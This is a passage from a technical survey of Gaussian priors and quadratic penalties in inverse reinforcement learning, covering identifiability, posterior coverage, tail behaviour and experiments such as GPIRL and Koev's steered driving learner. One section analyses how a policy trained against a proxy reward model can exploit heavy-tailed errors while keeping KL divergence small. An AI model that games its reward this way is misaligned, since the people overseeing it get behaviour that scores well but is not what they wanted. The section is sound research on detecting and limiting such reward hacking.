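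The reply works for its own case, but it gives no reason to prefer the quadratic penalty, because an L1 penalty, an anchor action or no penalty would do equally well there. It also raises a problem for Koev's designed target. With a fixed prior and enough data, the recovered policy approaches that of the drivers in the dataset, whatever the target. On unchanged roads, a target can therefore make the car more considerate only by overriding what the data show about the drivers. This requires either scarce data or a penalty that grows with the dataset.

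### Rewards and mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the driver turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and errors. We observe only the policy $p(R)$.

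For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward it cannot rule out is at least half the largest possible shortfall. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because someone who perfectly maximises $R$ and someone who perfectly minimises $-R$ act identically in all of them.

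The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something, and argue that this fails too. Any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

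- a reward of zero, with a planner that always produces the observed policy
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises immediate reward.

Each needs only a few extra lines of code beyond the policy, while a sensible account of a person's goals and biases needs more. Negating both the reward and the planner in the sensible account produces another account that fits equally well and is about as complex, but in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want.

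This theorem doesn't apply directly to a Gaussian prior, because a quadratic penalty measures distance from a centre, not program length. For example, a list of tiny random rewards has a long description but almost no penalty. But the same failures reappear in a simpler form if we stop assuming we know how rational the driver is.

If a confidence parameter $c$ multiplies the rewards in the junction example, the observed 80% fixes only the product of $c$ and the reward difference, at 1.386. A driver with $c=-1$ who prefers going by 1.386, but tends to choose the worse action, also waits 80% of the time. A Gaussian centred on zero gives both drivers' rewards the same density, because one is the negative of the other. If we allow any positive $c$, the sum of squared rewards falls from 0.96 at $c=1$ to 0.24 at $c=2$ and 0.01 at $c=10$. The penalised fit therefore favours an extremely precise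 driver who cares about almost nothing, unless a prior on $c$ prevents this. If we also allow a planner that ignores the reward, the most probable reward under that planner is the centre of the prior. A designer who centred the prior on a target reward would get that target back and might mistake it for a finding about the driver.

A non-zero target helps to distinguish a reward from its negative. With a target of 1 for waiting and 0 for going, and a variance of 1 for each, the prior makes a preference for waiting by 1.386 four times as probable as a preference for going by the same amount. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the target a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. They think such assumptions are necessary. Most of the methods here make another one by fixing the planner as a softmax with $c=1$, which does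 much more than the Gaussian prior to make the problem solvable.

One good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that complexity depends on the programming language. They acknowledge that the sensible pair would be the simplest in some contrived languages, so their argument relies on a "reasonable" language, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. A more practical reply is that we know a good deal about human planners. Experimenters can pay people for particular outcomes, so that the reward is largely known, and then record people's mistakes. Those records are evidence for a prior on planners, although applying that prior to driving assumes that people make similar mistakes on the road. People also tend to agree about when someone else is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that we share normative assumptions that a machine could use.

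A softmax planner is still a poor substitute for that knowledge, because it treats mistakes as random and human errors are often systematic. Suppose a driver keeps pulling out into small gaps because he underestimates the speed of oncoming cars. Under the softmax model, the best explanation is that he likes small gaps. A Gaussian prior centred on safe driving would weaken this inference at first, but each new recording of the same mistake adds evidence for it.

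## Accuracy, error bars and rare large rewards under a Gaussian prior

Behaviour constrains only part of the reward, such as the difference between waiting and going, and no penalty can recover the rest. For the constrained part, a quadratic penalty has several proven guarantees. Some depend only on the penalty's curvature, while others hold only if the Gaussian prior is roughly right about the rewards.

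### Existence, uniqueness and stability

Suppose the data term $L(r)$ is convex (it never curves downwards) and has a lower bound. Adding $\lambda\sum(r-r_0)^2$ gives an objective that curves upwards by at least $2\lambda$ in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. If new data change the slope of $L$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon/(2\lambda)$. For example, one more recorded action in a one-step choice changes the slope by at most $\sqrt2$, so with $\lambda=1/(2\tau^2)$ it moves the estimated rewards by at most $\sqrt2\,\tau^2$.

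This is Koev's fifth premise, and it holds whether or not anyone believes in the prior. But it requires the data term to be convex and the penalty to be positive in every direction, which a penalty averaged over the expert's data usually isn't.

The negative log-likelihood is convex in the rewards for a single choice, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it generally isn't for sequences with random transitions. Suppose overtaking leads to a clear road or a queue with equal probability, and our only recording shows the clear road. The driver also considered the queue when deciding to overtake, so the likelihood depends on rewards in the queue. If the driver is equally likely to take either option at each choice and there is no discounting, the curvature with respect to one of those rewards is about −0.047. A Gaussian prior makes the curvature positive only if the prior's precision exceeds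 about 0.047, meaning its variance is below about 21.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study a loss that is always convex, the best achievable soft value under a reward minus the reward the expert collected. It agrees with the negative log-likelihood when transitions are deterministic or data are unlimited, but differs from it when transitions are random and data are finite. In that case, a designer with a wide prior may have to choose between an exact MAP estimate and a guarantee that the minimum is unique.

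The guarantee does not hold for neural networks in any case, because the objective is not convex in the weights. In the two-weight network $r(x)=w_1w_2x$, gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero never moves, even if a steep slope would fit the data best. In larger networks, two training runs on the same recordings can reach different local minima, which can give different rewards outside the data.

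Other penalties give the same guarantees if their curvature stays above some positive number. Adding a small quadratic term to an L1 penalty is enough. This combination, called the elastic net, still sets many deviations to exactly zero.

### Faster learning from curvature

Curvature can also reduce the amount of data that learning needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study adversarial imitation learning, in which a program learns a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner tries to score well on that reward. They combine a KL penalty on the policy with a quadratic penalty on the reward,

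$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_h\Big(\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r_h^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[r_h^2]\Big),$$

where $h$ counts the steps of an episode and $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\omega=\tfrac12$, the data weights are those of LS-IQ.

After $K$ practice episodes and with $N$ expert trajectories, the gap between the learned solution and the optimum of the penalised problem is at most of order $1/K+1/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ordinary imitation of an expert who acts randomly, the best general guarantee is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 100 expert trajectories at the $1/N$ rate and 10,000 at the $1/\sqrt N$ rate.

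An example with a single feature shows why the penalty makes the loss shrink faster as $N$ grows. Let $g$ be the true difference between the expert's and learner's averages of that feature, estimated with an error $e$ of about $1/\sqrt N$. Without a penalty, the reward weight $r\in[-1,1]$ that maximises $gr$ depends only on the sign of $g$. Getting the sign wrong loses $2|g|$, which can be of order $1/\sqrt N$. With a penalty, we maximise $gr-\alpha r^2/2$, and using the estimate instead of $g$ loses only $e^2/(2\alpha)$, which is of order $1/N$.

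The proof uses the quadratic for this curvature and never treats it as a belief about rewards. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the fast rate applies to the penalised problem and does not carry over directly to imitation without penalties. A rough calculation shows why. The reward penalty distorts the problem by order $\alpha$, while the estimation error is of order $1/(\alpha N)$. Their total is smallest when $\alpha$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, which brings back the slow rate.

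The bound also grows without limit as $\omega$ approaches 1, where the penalty uses only expert data, as in IQ-Learn's theory and Koev's thesis. The reward is used here to reveal differences between expert and learner, so a small gap means good imitation, not necessarily an accurate estimate of what the expert values.

### The best linear estimate

Someone who doubts that rewards are Gaussian can still defend the quadratic penalty. Suppose a reward $r$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, with any shape of distribution, and a driver's rating $y$ adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If we estimate $r$ by $by$, the mean squared error is

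$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-by)^2\big]=(1-b)^2\tau^2+b^2\sigma^2.$$

The best choice is $b=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which gives the same estimate as the quadratic penalty. This result depends only on the mean and the variances. It extends to many rewards and ratings, with the covariance matrix in place of the variance. For functions, it is the projection that Kanagawa and colleagues describe.

If the noise is Gaussian, the quadratic estimate also has the smallest worst-case error among all estimates, linear or not. Its error is $\tau^2\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ whatever the shape of the prior, and no estimate has a smaller error when the prior is Gaussian, so every other estimate has a worst case at least as bad. This is the strongest defence of the quadratic for a designer who knows only the mean and covariance of the rewards.

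The best linear estimate can still be poor. Suppose 99% of rewards are 0 and the other 1% are 10 or −10, with equal probability. The variance is 1, so with unit noise the quadratic penalty halves every rating and gives a mean squared error of 0.5. About half of this error comes from the 1% of rewards that are large. Rounding each rating to the nearest of −10, 0 and 10 gives a mean squared error below 0.0001.

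The mean and covariance also have to be right. If the true variance is 1 but the prior variance is set to 100 or 0.01, the error rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The penalty does more harm when the true rewards vary more than the prior implies. If rewards have a standard deviation of 10 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the error is 25.25, compared with 1 for the raw ratings. In IRL, the variance of the true rewards is hard to check.

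Finally, the result applies to observations that are linear in the reward, which choices are not. When a driver makes a single choice between two actions, any estimate is linear in the outcome because there are only two outcomes, so the best linear estimate is the posterior mean. In the earlier example of one observed wait, the posterior mean was 1.21, while the quadratic penalty gave 1.04.

### How fast the posterior closes in on a function

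When the reward is a function of something continuous, such as speed, the question is whether the posterior gathers around the true function as data arrive, and how quickly. A posterior contracts at rate $\varepsilon_n$ if, after $n$ observations, nearly all its probability lies within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ of the truth. van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, showed that the rate is any $\varepsilon_n$ that satisfies

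$$\inf_{\|h-w_0\|<\varepsilon_n}\|h\|_k^2-\log\Pr\big(\|W\|<\varepsilon_n\big)\le n\,\varepsilon_n^2,$$

where $w_0$ is the true function and $W$ is a random draw from the prior. The first term is the squared kernel norm that a function needs in order to come within $\varepsilon_n$ of the truth. The second is large if draws from the prior rarely stay within $\varepsilon_n$ of zero.

For a Brownian-motion prior, the second term is of order $1/\varepsilon_n^2$. Setting this equal to $n\varepsilon_n^2$ gives $\varepsilon_n=n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A smoother true function does not improve this rate, because the data cannot smooth out the roughness of the prior. If the true function has two derivatives and the prior matches that smoothness, the rate is $n^{-2/5}$, and 16 times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about three. Castillo (2008), in *Lower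 bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, proved matching lower bounds in various settings, so the slow rates for mismatched priors do not come from a weakness in the proof.

The theorem covers classification with a logistic curve, such as a soft-optimal driver's one-time choice between waiting and going at varying speeds of the oncoming car. So a suitable Gaussian process prior can recover the difference between the two rewards as a function of speed, provided the true difference lies in the prior's support. That support contains every function that can be approximated arbitrarily well by functions of finite kernel norm.

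A designer who doesn't know the right smoothness can also stretch or compress the prior. *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2007) gives rescaled priors that reach the optimal rate. But the right amount of rescaling depends on the true function, so the designer still doesn't know which prior to use.

### Coverage

A posterior also gives error bars. A 95% credible set is a region that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage, by contrast, is how often the credible set would contain the true reward if we collected the data many times with that reward held fixed.

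For one reward with an $N(0,1)$ prior and one rating with unit noise, the 95% credible interval is half the rating plus or minus 1.39. The interval contains the true reward 99% of the time if that reward is 0, 41% of the time if it is 3, and almost never if it is −10. Averaged over rewards that are actually drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%, but that average gives little assurance to a designer who worries about one particular extreme reward.

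More data solve this problem when the number of rewards is fixed. With 100 ratings, coverage for a true reward of −10 rises to 83%, and it approaches 95% as the number of ratings grows. For a reward function, coverage can get worse with more data, because some detail is always too fine for the data to resolve, and the prior determines it.

Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, worked this out for indirect measurements. They describe an unknown function by coordinates $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$, which run from coarse features to fine ones when the coordinates are Fourier coefficients. The data are

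$$Y_i=\kappa_i\mu_i+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }1/n,$$

where $\kappa_i$ shrinks like $i^{-p}$, so a larger $p$ means that the measurement blurs fine detail more. The prior gives $\mu_i$ mean zero and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, and the true coordinates satisfy $\sum_i\mu_i^2\,i^{2\beta}<\infty$. So $\alpha$ describes the smoothness of the prior and $\beta$ that of the truth.

The posterior contracts at the rate $n^{-\min(\alpha,\beta)/(1+2\alpha+2p)}$, which is fastest when $\alpha=\beta$. Their worked example has $p=1$. The observer sees a noisy running total of a function and wants the function itself, much as one might want the reward at each moment from a record of accumulated reward. For a truth with $\beta=1$, the results are:

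| Smoothness of the prior | Contraction rate | Coverage of a 95% credible ball as data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (too rough) | $n^{-1/8}$ | Tends to 100% |
| 1 (matched) | $n^{-1/5}$ | Tends to 100% for each fixed function, but not uniformly |
| 2 (too smooth) | $n^{-1/7}$ | Tends to 0% for some functions |

In the last row, the posterior is in the wrong place, because the prior has smoothed away real detail, and too narrow. The analyst reports high confidence in a wrong function, and collecting more data doesn't help. Knapik and colleagues suggest using a prior slightly rougher than the truth. The estimate then converges a little more slowly, but its error bars are about the right size. Analysts are often inclined to choose a smooth prior instead because the estimate looks better.

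Credible intervals for an average of the function have the stated coverage in the limit if the average is smooth enough to cancel the blurring and the prior is not too smooth. A policy's value is a weighted average of rewards, so its error bars may be trustworthy even when those for the reward at a single speed aren't. For averages that do not cancel the blurring, the best prior smoothness is $\beta-\tfrac12$, instead of the $\beta$ that is best for estimating the whole function.

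*Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) later found the same pattern, with coverage near 0 for priors that are too smooth and near 1 for rough ones. Baek and Papagiannouli (2024), in *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, allow the data to depend nonlinearly on the unknown, as choices do on rewards. They prove that intervals for averages have at least the stated coverage in the limit, under smoothness assumptions and a compatibility condition between prior and likelihood. Their example is underground fluid flow, so anyone who wants the guarantee for driving data would have to check those conditions first.

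### One rating of −10

With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the width of the error bars depends on where and how often we observe, not on the values we observe. A surprising value therefore narrows them as much as an expected one would at the same point.

Suppose a driver rates a manoeuvre at −10, the noise has variance 1, and the prior is $N(0,1)$. The posterior has mean −5 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 95% interval runs from about −6.4 to −3.6 and excludes both the prior mean and the rating. Under this model, a rating of −10 or lower has a probability of less than one in a trillion, which is a good reason to doubt the model, but the posterior doesn't show the problem.

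How far a large rating shrinks depends on the shape of the prior. The unit-variance Laplace prior moves any large rating 1.41 towards zero, which gives an estimate of −8.6 here. A standard Cauchy prior pulls less strongly as the reward grows in magnitude, and its estimate is −9.8.

The designer's choice of estimate can change what the car does. Suppose a shortcut saves time worth 0.7 but has a 10% chance of leading to the outcome rated −10. If the rating is right, the shortcut's expected value is −0.3, so the car should avoid it. With the Gaussian estimate of −5, the expected value is +0.2, so the car takes it. With either the Laplace or the Cauchy estimate, the car correctly avoids it. Nine ratings of −10 would bring the Gaussian estimate to −9, but nine observations of a rare disaster are harder to collect than nine of an ordinary wait.

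The rating might also be a mistake; perhaps the driver meant to type −1. A Cauchy prior then gives an estimate of −9.8 for something almost harmless, while a Gaussian prior gives a less extreme −5. But a typing mistake is noise, so the better remedy is to change the assumption about the noise. A Gaussian prior on the reward combined with Cauchy noise gives −0.2.

| Prior on the reward | Noise in the rating | Most probable reward | Posterior standard deviation |
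|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | −5 | 0.71 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | −8.6 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy | Gaussian | −9.8 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian | Cauchy | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | −0.1 and −9.9, tied | 5.1 |

The last row seems the most sensible for someone who thinks that real disasters and typing errors are both possible. The posterior mean is −5, as in the first row, but the standard deviation is seven times as large. The two peaks show that the uncertainty is between a disaster and a typing error, so the analyst would know to ask the driver again.

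### Disasters that the expert avoids

IRL rarely provides a rating of −10, because its data are choices and a competent driver doesn't choose collisions. Suppose the driver waited on all 1,000 occasions when going would have caused a collision. Let $d$ be the reward for waiting minus the reward for going. The MAP estimate of $d$ is 6.4 with an $N(0,4)$ prior and 8.4 with a standard Cauchy prior. If the true difference is 15, both are far too low. These choices show that going is much worse than waiting, but they contain almost no information about whether the difference is 10 or 100.

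The full posteriors differ more than the estimates do. The Cauchy posterior gives about a 49% chance that $d$ exceeds 15, while the Gaussian posterior gives less than one chance in a billion. The Gaussian probability is so small entirely because the prior has a thin tail.

Heavy tails also cause problems. The Cauchy posterior here has an infinite mean, so a car that maximised expected reward would refuse any risk of going, however small the risk and whatever the gain. A Gaussian prior always gives finite expectations, as would a Laplace prior or a Cauchy prior with bounded rewards. A designer who cares about collisions would probably do better to set the penalty for them directly than to rely on the tail of any prior.

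### Errors in the reward and the programs that exploit them

A recovered reward often becomes the objective of another program, and optimizing it may lead that program into situations where the reward is wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for language models trained with a KL penalty. The model learns from a proxy reward $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error. The result depends on the tail of $X$, which is called heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

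With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true value is no better than that model's. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the errors were standard normal, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

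With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, the KL penalty works. If the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets it grow without limit. But Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of the true value, and they give an example in which errors occur only for outcomes of middling value. Selecting for a high proxy reward then stops improving the true value at a fixed level. (They put this level at 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, but their point stands.)

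They also tested two open reward models of the time. The rewards from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts that a chat model wrote. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They found no heavy tails, but they could not search every possible text, and later reward models could behave differently.

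Later research has kept the distinction between light and heavy tails and looked for better penalties. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. In the example above, it rises from about 11.5 for the first policy to 18.4 for the second, while KL falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

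For any error with a finite variance, a policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence. KL has no such bound. The choice of divergence for the policy can therefore matter a great deal, although it does not affect which prior to put on the reward.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) still assumes light-tailed noise in its guarantees for KL penalties, and lists heavy tails as an open problem. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that, when choosing among several answers from a model, the tail of the proxy reward affects whether to trust or discount high scores.

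The effect of strong optimisation depends on the tails of both the true reward and the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing, for several distributions, that strong optimisation stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. The same comparison applies to the rating of −10, which we believed under a heavy-tailed prior with light-tailed noise and dismissed when the tails were reversed.

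Clipping extreme rewards is a good idea only if the extremes are errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks, where profits really are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips the rewards, every loss beyond the limit counts the same, however large it is.

With a Gaussian prior and unit variances, the estimate is half the rating, so its error is half the noise minus half the true reward. If true rewards have heavy tails, so do the errors, even when the noise is Gaussian. An L1 estimate avoids this because it never differs from the rating by more than 1.41. An optimiser would not seek out a disaster that the Gaussian estimate scores at −5, since that is still a bad score, but it would accept too many gambles like the shortcut. If the noise has heavy tails, half the noise does too, so a program that later optimises the recovered reward under a KL penalty could still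 exploit the errors.

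## Experiments with Gaussian priors on rewards

Several IRL methods with Gaussian priors have done well in experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the prior's shape, because a Gaussian process also has a kernel and these methods usually change the model of the expert as well.

### Two early Gaussian-process methods

Qiao and Beling present two methods in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*. One is the quadratic program described earlier, for an expert who never errs. The other gives each action its own reward function over states, with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior whose kernel makes similar states have similar rewards. Here the expert can make mistakes. The probability that the expert prefers action $a$ to action $b$ is

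$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the expert is. The fit returns the MAP reward.

Qiao and Beling compared the quadratic program and the Gaussian process method with Ng and Russell's linear method on grids where a move succeeded 65% of the time. When the observer knew the expert's whole policy, all three methods found a reward that reproduced it. Qiao and Beling then timed how long a reinforcement learning program took to find the best policy from each reward. On a 30-by-30 grid, the averages over 50 simulations were 75.1 seconds for the linear method, 64.3 for the quadratic program and 35.1 for the Gaussian process. The quadratic program and the Gaussian process both have Gaussian priors, but the gap between them is much larger than the gap between the quadratic program and the linear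 method. Something other than the Gaussian shape must explain most of the improvement, perhaps the kernel or the new model of the expert. A reward that is quicker to optimise also isn't necessarily closer to the expert's.

Qiao and Beling took rewards learned from only some of the trajectories and tested them on 1,000 new grid problems. The Gaussian process led the learner to the expert's goal more often than the linear method did, especially with few observations. In a second task, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The method was given the expert's actions in only half of the states, but the recovered reward produced policies about as good as those from the true reward.

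Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a method called GPIRL that also learns which features of a state matter. Its kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\Lambda_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of a state. If a weight $\Lambda_i$ is near zero, feature $i$ hardly affects the reward. GPIRL fits the weights and the rewards together, assuming a soft-optimal expert.

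Levine and colleagues' main test, objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A state's reward is positive if it is within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative if it is near only the first colour, and zero otherwise. Other colours are distractions. Each demonstration was eight steps long. They compared GPIRL with three other methods: maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt), which makes the reward a weighted sum of features; MaxEnt with a Laplace prior; and FIRL, which constructs its own features. They repeated each test eight times and also tried the learned rewards on four new grids.

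With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and GPIRL consistently beat the other methods. It also did best in a highway simulator where the driver should go fast except near police vehicles. Its advantage there was modest on the original roads when the features were discrete, but large on new roads. Human demonstrations gave similar results to simulated ones.

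### The kernel and the Gaussian shape

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks where a weighted sum of features cannot represent the reward. They expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when the right features are already known. This suggests that GPIRL did better because it could represent the reward and pick out the relevant features, not because its prior was Gaussian.

The comparison methods don't isolate the effect of the prior either. The closest thing to a test of penalties is the comparison of the two versions of MaxEnt, where adding a Laplace prior improved the results. The experiments included no linear method with a Gaussian prior and no kernel method with a Laplace prior.

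GPIRL's penalty isn't really quadratic, because the kernel changes during the fit. For a single reward $u$ with prior variance $\beta$, the negative log-prior is

$$\frac{u^2}{2\beta}+\frac12\log\beta+\text{constant}.$$

If $\beta$ is fixed, this is a quadratic penalty. If we also minimise over $\beta$, the best value is $\beta=u^2$, and the penalty becomes $\log|u|$ plus a constant. Doubling a reward then adds about 0.69 to the penalty, however large the reward already is. The logarithm falls without limit as $u$ approaches zero, and GPIRL needs an extra prior on the kernel to prevent this kind of collapse. A Gaussian prior on rewards can also be combined with a sparsity penalty at a different level of the same model. GPIRL puts the penalty $\sum_i\log(\Lambda_i+1)$ on the feature weights, which gave the best results of the sparsity penalties Levine and colleagues tried. The review *Combining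 Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes a similar combination, a Gaussian process on the reward with an L1 penalty on the kernel's parameters.

Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a kernel to an older algorithm that uses no prior. They learned rewards from two expert players of a simple web game and used those rewards to set the points that new players could earn. Some groups that played with the new points did better than a control group. A kernel method can therefore learn useful rewards without a prior, but this experiment doesn't show how much a Gaussian prior would have added. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another, which makes the prior on rewards non-Gaussian. This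 method outperformed GPIRL on objectworld, both on the original grids and on new ones. The extra layer adds flexibility as well as changing the shape of the prior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior's shape. But it does show that a Gaussian prior wasn't the best available choice, even on the benchmark GPIRL is best known for.

### A recent successor

Both early methods return a single reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the whole posterior. A neural network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the optimal $Q$-values, including the correlations between them, and a further Gaussian approximation turns it into a distribution over rewards. Training minimises

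$$-\log P(D\mid\theta)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $q_\theta$ is the approximate posterior and $p$ is the prior.

The quadratic penalty reappears inside the KL term. For one reward with approximate posterior $N(\mu,s^2)$ and prior $N(m,\tau^2)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}-1-\log\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}\right).$$

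The first part is the usual quadratic penalty, applied to the posterior mean. The second part keeps the posterior variance from shrinking too far. The formula is exact and quick to compute, which is a good practical reason to choose a Gaussian but not evidence about rewards.

Bajgar and colleagues report strong performance on gridworlds, a lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games, and say theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. They test whether the approximate posterior is accurate, whether it leads to good policies, and whether it helps in choosing which demonstrations to request next. None of these tests concerns the shape of the prior. They also recommend training on some states the expert did not visit, because the method learns its uncertainty only where it has data.

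### Steering a learner with a designed target

Koev uses the quadratic penalty to choose between conflicting drivers. He trained three kinds of synthetic driver to maximise the score

$$R=\cos\theta\; r_{\text{env}}+\sin\theta\; r_{\text{social}}.$$

The individual reward $r_{\text{env}}$ covers progress, speed, arrival and collisions. The social reward $r_{\text{social}}$ is positive when the car slows down near approaching traffic and negative when it forces other cars to brake. The angle $\theta$ is 0° for the egoistic driver, 45° for the prosocial driver and 90° for the altruistic driver.

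The learner sees an equal mix of all three. One response to mixed data is to infer several rewards, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) does, letting the data determine how many are needed. Koev wants a single reward and lets the designer choose its character. He adds one term to IQ-Learn's loss, averaged over the demonstrations:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\lambda R)^2\big],$$

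where the designer picks the angle in $R$.

His main test is a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights. Once a second, the car chooses a target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second, and it has up to 20 seconds to cross. Plain IQ-Learn arrived in 23.6% of episodes, collided in 18.0% and ran out of time in the rest. With the added term, the averages over five random seeds were:

| Target angle | Learner's measured angle | Learner arrived | Expert arrived | Learner collided | Expert collided |
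|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (egoistic) | 0° | 55% | 70% | 29% | 29% |
| 45° (prosocial) | 30° | 46% | 54% | 23% | 25% |
| 90° (altruistic) | 131° | 1% | 0% | 11% | 29% |

The three learners learned from the same data but drove very differently, so the added term can steer the policy. Like the altruistic expert, the altruistic learner almost never arrives, because at 90° the score gives no weight to arriving.

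Koev measures the angle from a policy's average individual and social rewards, and counts a result near the target as a success. This test is weaker than it looks, because applying the same formula to the average returns he reports for the experts' demonstrations gives about −16°, 8° and 90°. The 8° belongs to the prosocial expert, which he trained on the 45° score. A policy measured at 30° is therefore closer to the 45° target than to the expert trained to maximise that score.

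He also argues that the prosocial learner combines the target's social character with driving skill from the whole dataset, citing its 23% collision rate against the expert's 25%. The standard deviations across seeds are 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. He says the seeds are there to account for random traffic. If they varied only the traffic, the standard deviations also leave out variation between training runs.

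In a smaller gridworld with 12,096 states, plain IQ-Learn learned to stop before the intersection and never cross. This may be because a driver who never crosses contributes many records of stopping at the line, while one who drives straight through contributes very few there. Egoistic and prosocial targets made the learner cross, with measured angles of −42° and 39°. The altruistic target gave 152°, the same as with no target.

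Koev varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 in this gridworld, using the egoistic target. Up to 0.5, the learner stayed near 152°. At 0.7 it began to change, slowly and unevenly across seeds. At 1.0 and above it reliably switched to about −42°, and the share of successful crossings rose from below 40% to nearly 100%. A quadratic penalty moves rewards gradually, but a car that takes the highest-valued action changes its behaviour only when the ranking of actions changes, which could explain the jump.

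### The prior that the loss implies

In Koev's general description of Tikhonov regularisation, $\lambda$ multiplies the whole penalty, so raising it keeps the reward closer to the target. In his own loss, $\lambda$ is inside the square and multiplies the target, so raising it moves the target further from zero without changing the strength of the penalty.

IQ-Learn's own chi-squared term, $r^2/(4\alpha)$, also belongs to the prior. Koev uses $\alpha=0.5$, which makes it $\tfrac12r^2$. Adding the two quadratic terms and completing the square gives

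$$\tfrac12r^2+(r-\lambda R)^2=\tfrac32\Big(r-\tfrac23\lambda R\Big)^2+\tfrac13\lambda^2R^2.$$

The last term doesn't contain $r$. For each recorded visit, the implied prior is therefore a Gaussian centred on $\tfrac23\lambda R$ with precision 3, whatever the value of $\lambda$. (Koev's formula also multiplies the expert's reward by a weight that, taken literally, would penalise its square again. This calculation sets the weight to 1, which gives the standard chi-squared version.)

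The table compares the written loss with the more usual form, $\tfrac12r^2+\lambda(r-R)^2$.

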